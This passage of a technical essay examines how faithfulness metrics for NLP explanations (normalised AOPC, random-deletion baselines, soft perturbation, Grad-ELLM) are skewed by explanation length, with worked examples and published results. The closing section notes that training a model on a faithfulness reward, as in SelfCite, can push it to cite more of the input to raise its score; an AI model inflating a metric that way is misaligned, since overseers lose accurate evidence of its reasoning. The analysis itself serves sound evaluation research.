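| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer tokens. Dividing by the null difference would not help, since that difference is 1 for both models.

Edin and colleagues therefore work out the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the tokens can reach on a given model and input, and place the score between them:

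normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This is the formula in their algorithm. The equation in the main text subtracts the highest value in the numerator instead, which would give the best ordering 0 and the worst −1, so it appears to be a misprint.

Deleting the least important tokens first keeps the most important ones, so a method's AOPC in reverse order is its average sufficiency gap. The lowest possible AOPC is therefore also the best possible average sufficiency gap, and the same two limits apply to both measures.

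The limits can differ so much that raw scores from two models don't even overlap. Edin and colleagues add an OR model and an AND model, each of which has one pair of tokens worth 0.7 and another worth 0.3. The last column below rescales a raw score of 0.60:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | What 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, weight spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Additive, weight concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
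| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | cannot occur |

The worst possible ordering for the AND model beats the best possible ordering for the OR model.

Trained models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews (median length five words), the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared raw AOPC across models, and their own results cast doubt on those comparisons.

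### What the search costs

An exact search tries every ordering, and 12 tokens have about 479 million of them. The model's output depends only on which tokens are missing, so a program that stores its results needs just 4,096 model runs for 12 tokens, but each additional token doubles that number. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. This search starts with every possible first deletion and keeps the B orderings with the highest totals so far. It then extends each one by every remaining token, keeps the best B again, and repeats this until no tokens remain. A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the other limit. For n tokens, the two searches together take about B × n² model runs.

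With a beam of 5, running BERT on a data-centre graphics processor, the search took around a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. Most of the datasets needed no wider beam. News headlines and summaries, with a median of 37 words, needed a beam of 1,000 before the limits stopped changing, or nearly 1.4 million model runs per text. Edin and colleagues suspect that tokens in these texts matter only in combination, so that a narrow search discards a good ordering before its effect shows. A search that misses the best ordering underestimates the highest AOPC, and a good method can then score above 1.

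They took the idea of the search from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, who drew the more awkward conclusion that if a program can find an ordering with a nearly maximal score, that ordering might as well be the explanation. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, their search reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random orderings. With a beam of 1, the search still reached 0.717 in less than a tenth of LIME's running time.

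Zhou and Shah then tested whether such orderings find the words a model uses. They gave the training texts random labels, altered the texts to reveal the new labels, and trained models on the result. When the clue was a single inserted word, the search and LIME both ranked it first every time. When the clue was a whole sentence inserted only in texts with one of the two labels, the search placed 92% of the revealing words at the top and LIME placed 84%. But when the clues were small substitutions such as "the" for "a", made in texts with either label, the search found 60% and the Shapley method 65%. So a normalised AOPC of 1 means that no ordering scores higher on the deletion test, but it doesn't guarantee that the ordering is the most accurate account of the model.

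### Rankings of models and rankings of methods

Edin and colleagues applied eight explanation methods to twelve fine-tuned models, all of them small by present standards. They measured how far normalisation changed the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
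|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Long film reviews | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In most rows, normalisation reordered the models more than the methods. The exception is sufficiency on sentence pairs, where only the order of the methods changed. The figures for models come from few comparisons because the twelve models are spread over five training sets, but the toy examples give good reason to expect the general pattern.

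The order of the methods should not change on a single input, since every method is rescaled by the same two limits. The small shifts come from averaging over inputs, as with methods P and Q above. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising when comparing models or interpreting a score by itself, but say it is unnecessary for ranking methods on one model. Some differences between models remained after normalisation. For the best method, normalised comprehensiveness on the longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Without normalisation, it would have been unclear whether such a difference reflected the explanations or only the models' limits.

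The correction doesn't depend on explanation length. Each ordering contains all n tokens, and the limits depend on the model and the input, so a tester can't use the correction to decide whether to show two tokens or six. It doesn't remove the influence of text length either. In the ten-token model, the lowest and highest AOPC are 0.205 and 0.675, and B's ranking has a normalised score of 0.85. If the input gains 90 tokens of zero weight and B's method ranks them last, the score rises to 0.99. The ranking still puts token 2 in seventh place, but the mistake now affects five lengths out of a hundred instead of five out of ten. Edin and colleagues suggest the same cause for a pattern in their data, namely that most deletions on long texts have no effect and bring the scores and the limits closer together.

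### Best and worst sets of the same size

The same idea can be adapted to explanations of different lengths by taking the limits over *sets of k tokens* instead of whole orderings:

same-size score = (comprehensiveness − lowest for k tokens) / (highest for k tokens − lowest for k tokens)

This is a construction for illustration, not a published metric. In the ten-token model, the highest value for k tokens is the sum of the k largest weights and the lowest is the sum of the k smallest:

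| Explanation | k | Comprehensiveness | Lowest for k | Highest for k | Same-size score | Average score of a random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.27 |
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.32 |
| B | 6 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Whole input | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | undefined | undefined |

B rightly loses its advantage over A, because some sets of six tokens are better than B's, while no pair is better than A's. But C ties with A, and so would the best three tokens or the best nine, since every set that is the best of its size scores 1. The score measures how well a method chose its tokens, given how many it named, so it can't be used to decide which length is best.

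The limits are also harder to find in a real model, where the best set of six tokens may not contain the best set of five. A text of 20 tokens has 38,760 sets of six, and a text of 100 tokens has about 1.2 billion, so the tester would again have to search and risk missing the extremes.

The last column of the table shows that six tokens chosen at random from this input score 0.56 on average, while two score 0.32. A longer set includes some heavy tokens by chance, and the few tokens it leaves out can't all be heavy. B's 0.72 is therefore much less impressive than it looks beside A's 1, and a method with no skill could raise its average score by naming more tokens.

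## Can a random deletion of the same size serve as the zero point?

If deleting more tokens raises the score even when the tokens are chosen at random, the average score of random deletion is a natural zero point. The tester draws many random sets of k tokens from the same input, deletes each set in turn, and averages the drops in the model's output. This average is the random reference for length k, and an explanation that names k tokens gets credit only for the part of its drop that exceeds the reference.

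A random deletion of the same size reflects both causes of the rise in scores with length. Its score also climbs toward the null difference as more tokens are deleted, and the text it leaves is damaged. Zhao and Aletras found in 2023 that the scores of randomly ranked tokens rose with explanation length, just as the scores of real methods did.

### Difference, ratio or rank

Write r(k) for the random reference and s(k) for the standard deviation of the random sets' scores. The tester can then calculate:

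excess = comprehensiveness − r(k)

ratio = comprehensiveness / r(k)

standardised excess = (comprehensiveness − r(k)) / s(k)

For the sufficiency gap, the excess is the random sets' average gap minus the explanation's gap. Another option is to count how many of the random sets the explanation scores better than.

In the ten-token model, the average weight is 0.08, so a random set of k tokens loses 0.08k on average. The variance of the weights, σ², is 0.00866, and the formula for sampling without replacement gives:

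s(k)² = k × σ² × (n − k) / (n − 1)

| Explanation | k | Comprehensiveness | Random reference | Excess | Ratio | Standardised excess | Sets of k tokens it beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 44 of 45 |
| B | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 145 of 210 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Whole input | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 of 1 |

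Every version ranks B below A and C, but the ratio ranks C above A. In an additive model, r(k) is k times a constant, so for a single input the ratio ranks explanations in the same order as the per-token score and likewise favors naming one token.

The excess penalises extra tokens less severely, because adding one raises it if that token's weight is above the average weight in the input. When the tokens are ranked correctly, the excess peaks at three and four tokens (0.36 for both), the standardised excess at two, and the ratio at one. The length that scores best therefore depends on which measure the tester calculates from the same random sets.

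If we score an explanation by how many random sets of the same size it beats, the maximum score depends on its length. C selects the best possible token, but a random draw picks the same token 10% of the time. A test that requires an explanation to be in the top 5% would reject every one-token explanation of a ten-token text.

The random reference has a clear advantage over division by k when the model isn't additive. In the sigmoid example with eight equal tokens, division favoured naming six tokens over one. Since every set of k tokens scores the same, the random reference gives an excess of 0 and a ratio of 1 at every length. A zero excess means that the explanation's tokens scored no better than a random selection of the same size. Those tokens can still affect the output, as all eight do here.

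In the AND case, an incomplete explanation can still score higher than a complete one. If the model needs two of ten tokens, naming one of the two gives an excess of 0.64, while naming both gives 0.50, because a random pair includes at least one of them 38% of the time.

Subtracting the random reference also corrects less for deletion size in long texts. If the ten-token input gains 90 tokens of zero weight, the random reference shrinks to 0.008k. A's excess becomes 0.48 and B's 0.53, so B regains its lead. The two excesses are equal when the input is 40 tokens long. The ratio and the standardised excess still rank A above B, but their values grow with the added tokens (A's ratio rises from 3.1 to 31), even though the model relies on the same words.

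### What subtraction changes in practice

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, proposed the random reference as a yardstick after getting a surprising result. They trained BERT on one kind of review and tested explanations on other kinds, expecting faithfulness to fall. It often appeared to rise. These are the average comprehensiveness scores, divided by the null difference, for a model trained on Yelp reviews and explained with DeepLift, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input:

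| Test data | DeepLift | Random ranking | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Long film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Subtracting the random score removes the apparent improvement. The model had become more sensitive to missing words in general, and DeepLift was no better at finding the important ones. In other cases, a method did worse than random. For example, when a model was trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, attention weights scored 0.22 and random rankings scored 0.27.

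Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that an explanation is more faithful the further it scores above random. This is reasonable for methods compared at the same lengths on the same model, as theirs were, but it doesn't automatically extend to explanations of different lengths, as the ten-token example shows.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, built the random reference into a single score for a whole ranking. They masked a growing share of the tokens, retrained the model at each step, and plotted its performance. Their score is the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the explanation, divided by the area that an explanation would get if its first masking step reduced performance to the level with everything masked. A method that does worse than random gets a negative score.

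Applied to the ten-token model's output without retraining, this formula gives an average over all ten lengths of 0.65 for a correct ranking and 0.45 for B's. The correct ranking scores below 1 because no single token accounts for the whole null difference. The zero point is therefore the same for every model, but the best achievable score varies between models. Edin and colleagues later addressed this problem by searching for the best ordering.

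Retraining changes the model being tested. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, instead masked random shares of the text in half of each training batch so that a single model could handle any amount of masking. They define a ranking as faithful only if masking its top tokens hurts performance more than masking random tokens.

### When the random score is near zero

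Ratios become unstable when random deletions have little effect. DeYoung and colleagues reported random scores for all seven of their datasets in 2019, averaged over ten runs. On the yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the random comprehensiveness was 0.000, so any ratio would be undefined or enormous. On the reports of medical trials it was −0.001:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Minus random | Divided by random |
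|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.047 | −46 |
| LIME | 0.006 | 0.007 | −6 |
| Attention | −0.002 | −0.001 | 2 |

Attention is the only method that did worse than random, and the only one whose ratio is above 1. The subtraction gives the sensible order. (The classifiers on these two datasets performed poorly, which probably contributed to the tiny scores.)

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, do divide the explanation's score by the random score. They compared models trained on one language with models trained on about a hundred, using five explanation methods and tasks in five languages. In French, the average comprehensiveness ratio was 1.51 for a RoBERTa model trained only on French and 1.06 for its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R. Their random scores are apparently large enough to avoid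 the extreme values above, but a ratio can't show whether two models differ in the explanation's score or in the random score. An explanation score of 0.15 with a random score of 0.10 gives the same ratio, 1.5, as 0.60 with 0.40.

If both scores for an input have already been divided by the null difference, dividing the explanation's score by the random score cancels that division. Zhao and Aletras applied both corrections, so the null difference can affect their result only through clipping and the way they average over inputs.

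A difference can mislead too if random deletions already push the output close to its minimum. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether image classifiers become easier to interpret after pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero. One test deleted pixels in the order given by an explanation and averaged the probability of the predicted class, so lower was better. Another inserted pixels into a blank image in the same order, so higher was better. Zhang repeated both with random orders on the same 2,000 images. The pruned model below had lost 90% of its weights and then been trained to imitate the original:

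| Measure | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, explanation | 0.216 | 0.076 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.394 | 0.082 |
| Gain over random, deletion | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Insertion, explanation | 0.599 | 0.321 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.394 | 0.082 |
| Gain over random, insertion | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Insertion divided by confidence on the full image | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The pruned model loses confidence when any pixels disappear, even in random order, and Zhang attributes its better raw deletion score to this fragility rather than to better explanations. But a gain of 0.01 over the random order doesn't prove that the pruned model's explanations are useless, because the random average is already so low that even a perfect order could gain at most 0.08.

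On insertion, the two corrections give opposite results. After pruning, the gain over random rises slightly, while the score divided by the model's confidence falls. Dividing by confidence adjusts for the pruned model's less certain predictions on intact images, while subtracting the random score adjusts for how it responds to incomplete ones. A study that reported only one of these numbers could therefore find either a rise or a fall, depending on which it used.

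Long explanations have a similar limit. As k approaches n, random sets contain nearly every token, and their scores approach the null difference. In the ten-token model, the best nine tokens score 0.80 and the random reference is 0.72, so no nine-token explanation can have an excess above 0.08. If a model depends on most of its input, even an accurate explanation will have a small excess.

### Which random sets to draw

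The random deletion should remove as many tokens as the explanation does on each input. Sun and colleagues' dynamic threshold matches the lengths of real explanations input by input, but their random baseline uses the average number of tokens across the dataset. Sun's 2026 thesis keeps this choice. Using the average can change the zero point. Suppose explanations name two tokens in a ten-token text whose tokens have an average weight of 0.08, and ten tokens in a 100-token text whose tokens have an average weight of 0.008. Random sets of matching sizes score 0.16 and 0.08, for an average of 0.12. If both sets instead contain six tokens, the average length, they score 0.48 and 0.048, for an average of 0.26.

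This mismatch makes the explanations look worse than they are. The effect would be strongest where text lengths vary widely and longer texts have longer explanations. In the study, token pairs based on integrated gradients mostly scored below the random baseline on comprehensiveness. The mismatch may have contributed, but it can't be the only cause, because single tokens and span pairs always scored above the same baseline.

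Ideally, random sets should also match the explanation in whether their tokens are scattered or grouped into phrases. Scattered deletions break up a text more than deleting whole phrases does, so comparing a phrase explanation with scattered random tokens can be too strict on comprehensiveness and too lenient on sufficiency.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, controlled for shape in an experiment with people. Participants saw only part of a film review and guessed its sentiment. The random version had the same number of words as the model's explanation, divided into the model's average number of segments. With 10% of the review visible, participants were right 61% of the time with the explanation and 63% with the random text. The explanations did better at greater lengths. The experiment measured usefulness to readers,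 not faithfulness, but the same sampling scheme would work for deletion tests. The random phrases of Ray Choudhury and colleagues come close to this scheme.

The tester must also decide whether random sets may include the explanation's own tokens. If they may not, A's reference falls from 0.16 to 0.075 and its excess rises to 0.425. This counts A's success in finding the two heaviest tokens twice, since the random sets can no longer contain them. B has no such reference, because only four tokens remain outside it, too few for a random set of the same size.

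*Thought Anchors* (2025) ran into the same problem when it disabled attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Its control was normally a random set of unselected heads from the same layers, but when the selection covered more than half of a layer, the paper used the lowest-scoring heads instead. With 60% of a layer selected, the selection and the control had to share 20% of the layer's heads.

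The result can reverse depending on where the random deletions are drawn from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly carry out a particular task. A circuit passed if removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size in at least 90% of comparisons. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the one for completing Python documentation failed when they came from the whole network.

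### How many draws are enough

Shi and colleagues tested whether a circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits, using 100 random draws and a 5% significance level. By the binomial formula, the circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass. No circuit could pass with only ten draws, because one that beats exactly 90% of random circuits would beat all ten 35% of the time.

Estimating an average takes fewer draws. The standard error of the average is s(k) divided by the square root of the number of draws. For B, s(6) is 0.152, so ten draws give an error of about 0.05, half of B's excess, and 100 draws reduce it to 0.015. These errors largely average out over a dataset, and ten draws on each of 200 similar inputs would leave an error of about 0.003. The ten runs of DeYoung and colleagues are therefore reasonable for comparing dataset averages but not for judging one explanation.

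Small samples of random deletions are riskiest when a few parts of the input or model matter far more than the rest. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares removing chosen layers from a small Qwen model with five random removals of the same size. Results for removing six random layers varied widely because some draws included critical early layers. In the ten-token model, a random pair includes token 1 only a fifth of the time, so five draws all miss it in about a third of experiments. When they do, the reference averages 0.11 instead of 0.16, and A's ratio rises from 3.1 to about 4.5 although the explanation is the same.

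## How is length controlled when tokens are dropped in proportion to their scores?

A random reference still has to match a given number of tokens. In 2023 Zhao and Aletras proposed a test without a cut-off, objecting that deleting the top k tokens treats those tokens as equally important. Two methods that both pick "like" and "movie" then get the same score, even if they disagree about which word matters more.

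Their alternative, soft perturbation, uses the importance scores as probabilities. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. If a token's score is a, on a scale from 0 to 1, the tester keeps each number in its vector with probability a and otherwise sets it to zero. A token with a score of 0.81 keeps about 81% of its vector, and one with a score of 0.01 loses nearly all of it. That is the test of sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the tester keeps each number with probability 1 − a, so the most important tokens suffer the most damage. With N for the null difference (measured here against an input of zeros), the two scores are:

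soft sufficiency = 1 − (p(x) − p(x with important tokens kept)) / N

soft comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x with important tokens removed)) / N

Higher is better for both, and a rise in probability counts as a fall of zero.

Zhao and Aletras checked how often each metric ranks a real explanation above random scores, the same test that the 2022 comparison of faithfulness metrics used. Across four classification datasets, soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time, and ordinary comprehensiveness, averaged over five lengths, did so 39% of the time. For sufficiency, the figures were 46% and 35%. The soft versions did better, but choosing at random would score 50%. Results also varied widely around these averages: on news articles, soft comprehensiveness ranked the real explanation higher 65% of the time, and soft sufficiency only 29%.

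### From classifiers to text generators

A text generator chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, found that the probability of any one token is too sensitive for this test. After a perturbation it often drops almost to zero, whichever explanation the tester used. They therefore compare the model's whole probability distribution before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

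H(P, Q) = √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ) / √2

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.64, 0.36 and 0 to the three words in its vocabulary. One perturbation changes them to 0.36, 0.64 and 0, and another to 0.36, 0 and 0.64. The first word loses 0.28 in both cases, but the Hellinger distance is 0.20 for the first perturbation and 0.72 for the second, which moves most of the probability to a word that had none. The distance has no sign, so a perturbation that makes the model more confident also counts as a change.

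H₀ is the distance between the output on the full text and the output on an input of zeros. Soft comprehensiveness becomes the distance after removal divided by H₀. For soft sufficiency, the distance after keeping is divided by H₀ and the result is subtracted from 1, with negative values set to zero.

Zhao and Shan used these measures to test their own attribution method, ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces random tokens with substitutes from another language model and updates the scores. They compared it with seven other methods on six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and it had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. They report the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and the score for random attributions. On prompts built to elicit one particular word, such as "Tokyo" after a mention of Japan, ReAGent averaged 5.4 on comprehensiveness and the runner-up averaged 1.9.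 If the logarithm is natural, 5.4 means about 220 times the random score. A ratio that large is possible only if dropping tokens according to random attributions hardly changed the output, which raises the question of how much text each method removed.

### The sum of the scores

Soft perturbation has no fixed k, but the scores still determine how many tokens are perturbed on average. If the tester keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, the expected number of kept tokens is the sum of the scores. For comprehensiveness, the same sum is the expected number of removed tokens. This sum differs greatly between methods. For example, ReAGent's last step makes its scores add up to 1, so unless the tester rescales them, the test keeps one token on average, regardless of the prompt's length.

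Suppose an additive model reads four tokens with weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the null difference is 0.80. One method gives sharp scores that differ widely between tokens, and another gives flat ones:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Expected tokens kept | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 0.52 |
| Flat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.75 |

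In an additive model, both soft measures equal the sum of each token's score times its weight, divided by the null difference, so one column shows both. The flat method gets the best result even though it doesn't distinguish token 1 from token 2. A method that gave every token a score of 1 would get a perfect 1 on both measures, just as an explanation that includes the whole input does under the ordinary test.

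One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. For a news report about a softball team, the top 20% of tokens from integrated gradients did no better than random tokens on ordinary comprehensiveness (0.186 against 0.194). Integrated gradients scored 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, while random scores got 0.003 and 0.315. Zhao and Aletras count this in favour of the soft metrics, because the importance was spread evenly over the text and any 20% of it would miss most of the evidence. But evenly high scores would keep nearly every token in the soft sufficiency test and remove nearly every token in the soft comprehensiveness test, which would produce these figures whatever the model relied on.

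Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, identified the problem and measured it. They explained the outputs of a Llama model on film reviews and recorded how many words each method was expected to keep:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Five gradient methods | 18–21 | 0.086–0.091 | 0.005–0.006 |
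| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

(Value Zeroing blanks out one token at a time and measures the effect on the model's internal representations. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.)

Random scores beat all the gradient methods on sufficiency, probably because they kept about four times as many words. The number of words doesn't explain every difference in score, though, since attention kept only one word fewer than integrated gradients but scored 0.052 against 0.089.

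The comprehensiveness column is less trustworthy. If random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every token has a 50% chance of being kept in either test, so both tests change the text in the same way. The two results for random scores should then add up to at least 1, but they add up to 0.137.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used both soft and ordinary metrics to test whether explanations are equally faithful for sentences about men and about women. They adopted the soft metrics because they considered them more accurate. If a method's scores were higher on average for one group, the soft metrics could show a disparity for that reason alone.

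### Raising the scores to a power

Huang and Chan's correction gives every method the same retaining probability, π, which is the average of its scores. They raise each score to a power α, chosen so that

(a₁^α + a₂^α + … + aₙ^α) / n = π

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a power below 1 raises them and a power above 1 lowers them. α generally has no formula, but it can be found by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that must contain it.

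Take a target of π = 0.5 for the four-token example. The sharp scores average 0.335 as they stand (α = 1), which is too low. At α = 0 every score becomes 1, which is too high. Halfway between, at α = 0.5, the scores are 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, and their average is exactly 0.5. The flat scores start at 0.70 and have to come down, which takes α = 2:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Expected tokens kept | Soft score |
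|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Flat, α = 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.57 |

The sharp method now wins, which is right, since it puts more of the same budget on the heaviest token.

Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and report the area under the resulting curve, so that the result does not depend on one value of π. For comprehensiveness, their formula uses the adjusted probabilities to remove tokens, so a "retaining probability" of 0.8 means that the test removes 80% of the text. They draw three perturbed texts at each step, which makes 114 per input and method for the two measures together. Ordinary comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap together need two.

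### Results after the correction

These are the averages over five datasets. Two contain film reviews, one contains yes/no questions about a passage, and two involve open-ended writing:

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |
| Attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
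| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Input × gradient | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 0.328 | 0.793 | 0.334 | 0.399 |
| DeepLift | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Saliency | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |

The correction changes the rankings. On the film reviews in the earlier table, attention had scored below all five gradient methods on sufficiency. With equal retaining probabilities, attention scores 0.526 and the gradient methods score between 0.384 and 0.420. Keeping so little text apparently contributed a lot to attention's poor raw result.

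Random scores came second on those reviews both before and after the correction, so keeping more words can't be the only reason they do well. Across the combinations of dataset, model and measure, the seven methods other than Grad-ELLM beat random scores in only 18 of 140 comparisons. Grad-ELLM beat random scores in 13 of 20, but in none of the five for comprehensiveness on Mistral.

Huang and Chan suggest that random removal hurts Mistral so much because its attention design makes it rely on the text more evenly than Llama does. That may be part of the reason, but random scores also beat almost every method on Llama.

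An ordinary test in the same paper suggests that the methods rank words better than their soft-test results imply. On the two film-review datasets, Huang and Chan restored words in ranked order, 5% at a time, and counted how often the model's prediction still differed from the original. Every method beat the random order on average, with both models. Value Zeroing did best on Llama, though it has the lowest average in three of the four columns above. The soft test evidently responds to something other than whether a method ranks the right words first. Huang and Chan agree, saying that it rewards scores that are "well-calibrated probabilities of importance".

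### What the power changes

The corrected test probably cannot measure calibration. In the example, the sharp method gave token 1 a score 81 times as high as token 4's, and the correction reduces that ratio to 9. A rival method that originally produced 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10 would get the same result at every π, because each set of scores is a power of the other. At most one of the two methods can be calibrated, but the correction removes the difference between their scores before the test evaluates them.

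Halving all of the sharp method's scores would change the result, even though the ranking and the proportions would stay the same. Reaching π = 0.5 would then take a power of about 0.31, which gives 0.76, 0.59, 0.46 and 0.20, and the soft score would drop from 0.66 to 0.61. Many attribution methods have no natural scale, so someone has to map their scores to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of mapping still affects the comparison.

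Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so tokens with a score of exactly zero are always dropped, and a method's average retaining probability can't exceed its share of non-zero scores. Scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0 and 0, for example, can't average more than 0.5, however small the power. At a nominal π of 0.95, such a method would keep half the text while other methods kept nearly all of it. Grad-ELLM itself sets a token's score to zero whenever its estimated contribution is negative. A score of exactly 1 also stays the same under any power, which limits how low the average can go. Huang and Chan's definition excludes this case, but scaling scores by their maximum produces it. In an 18-token sentence, one such score keeps the average above 0.055, so the lowest step of the sweep can't be reached.

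When two explanations have the same average score, they keep the same number of tokens only in expectation. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 always keep two tokens, while four scores of 0.5 keep all or none of them one time in eight. In an additive model, this variation averages out. If the output depends on two particular tokens appearing together, the first set of scores either always keeps both or never does, while the second keeps both a quarter of the time. As with any matching by count, the kept tokens can also differ in how much information they carry.

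### Zeroed vectors and dense maps

Zhao and Aletras hoped soft perturbation would avoid unnatural inputs, since it rarely erases a whole token. Huang and Chan's version loses much of that benefit because it either keeps or zeroes each token's entire vector. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, zeroing also hurt BERT far more than substituting the mask token did.

Some of the corrected comprehensiveness scores are above 1, which means that zeroing part of the text moved the model's output further than zeroing all of it. On the yes/no questions with Llama, random token scores reached 2.381 and Grad-ELLM reached 2.462. Such values can dominate an average. Value Zeroing had the lowest comprehensiveness on four of Llama's five datasets, but its 2.396 on Wikipedia biographies lifted its average above attention's.

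Huang and Chan tried a variant that reuses the attention pattern from the intact text, so that missing tokens can't disrupt the model's attention. This addresses one source of damage, but the zeroed vectors remain. The nine methods scored similarly, all between 0.601 and 0.664 in one set of averages.

Another objection is that the metric favours dense maps, in which many tokens have substantial scores, and that Grad-ELLM is designed to produce such maps. It replaces the usual attention weights with a version that spreads importance over more tokens. On Llama, this change made Grad-ELLM do worse on the ordinary tests, which delete or restore words in order of score. Huang and Chan acknowledge that these tests put dense maps at a disadvantage, because a little noise can swap the order of tokens with similar scores.

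In a later version of the paper, they reply that random scores are also dense and nearly uniform, yet perform poorly under the corrected metrics, so density alone doesn't produce a high score. The reasoning is sound, but the averages in the table above, which come from the earlier version, suggest that it does. Random scores and Grad-ELLM, the two that kept by far the most words before the correction, take the top two places in three of the four columns. That doesn't prove a bias toward density, since Grad-ELLM may also be a good method. A fairer test would apply the looser attention to a rival method, or remove it from Grad-ELLM, and measure how much the corrected scores change.

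## What happens when a model chooses how much of the input to cite?

A tester who compares ranked explanations can set their length, because a ranking can be cut anywhere. When a language model explains its own answer, the model determines how much of the input to cite. If developers also train it to get a high faithfulness score, citing more of the input is often the easiest way to raise that score. Training can then lead the model to cite more, so the effect of length on the score changes the model's behaviour as well as distorting comparisons between methods.

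### A reward that grows with the citation

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used a faithfulness score as a training signal. Their model answers questions about long documents and, after each statement, cites the numbers of the sentences that support it. For a statement s, a document C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is:

reward = [log p(s|C) − log p(s|C∖E)] + [log p(s|E) − log p(s|C)] = log p(s|E) − log p(s|C∖E)

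The first bracket is comprehensiveness, measured in log-probability. The second is the sufficiency gap with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. Both favour longer citations, so their sum does too. The sum equals the null difference when the model cites the whole document, and minus the null difference when it cites nothing.

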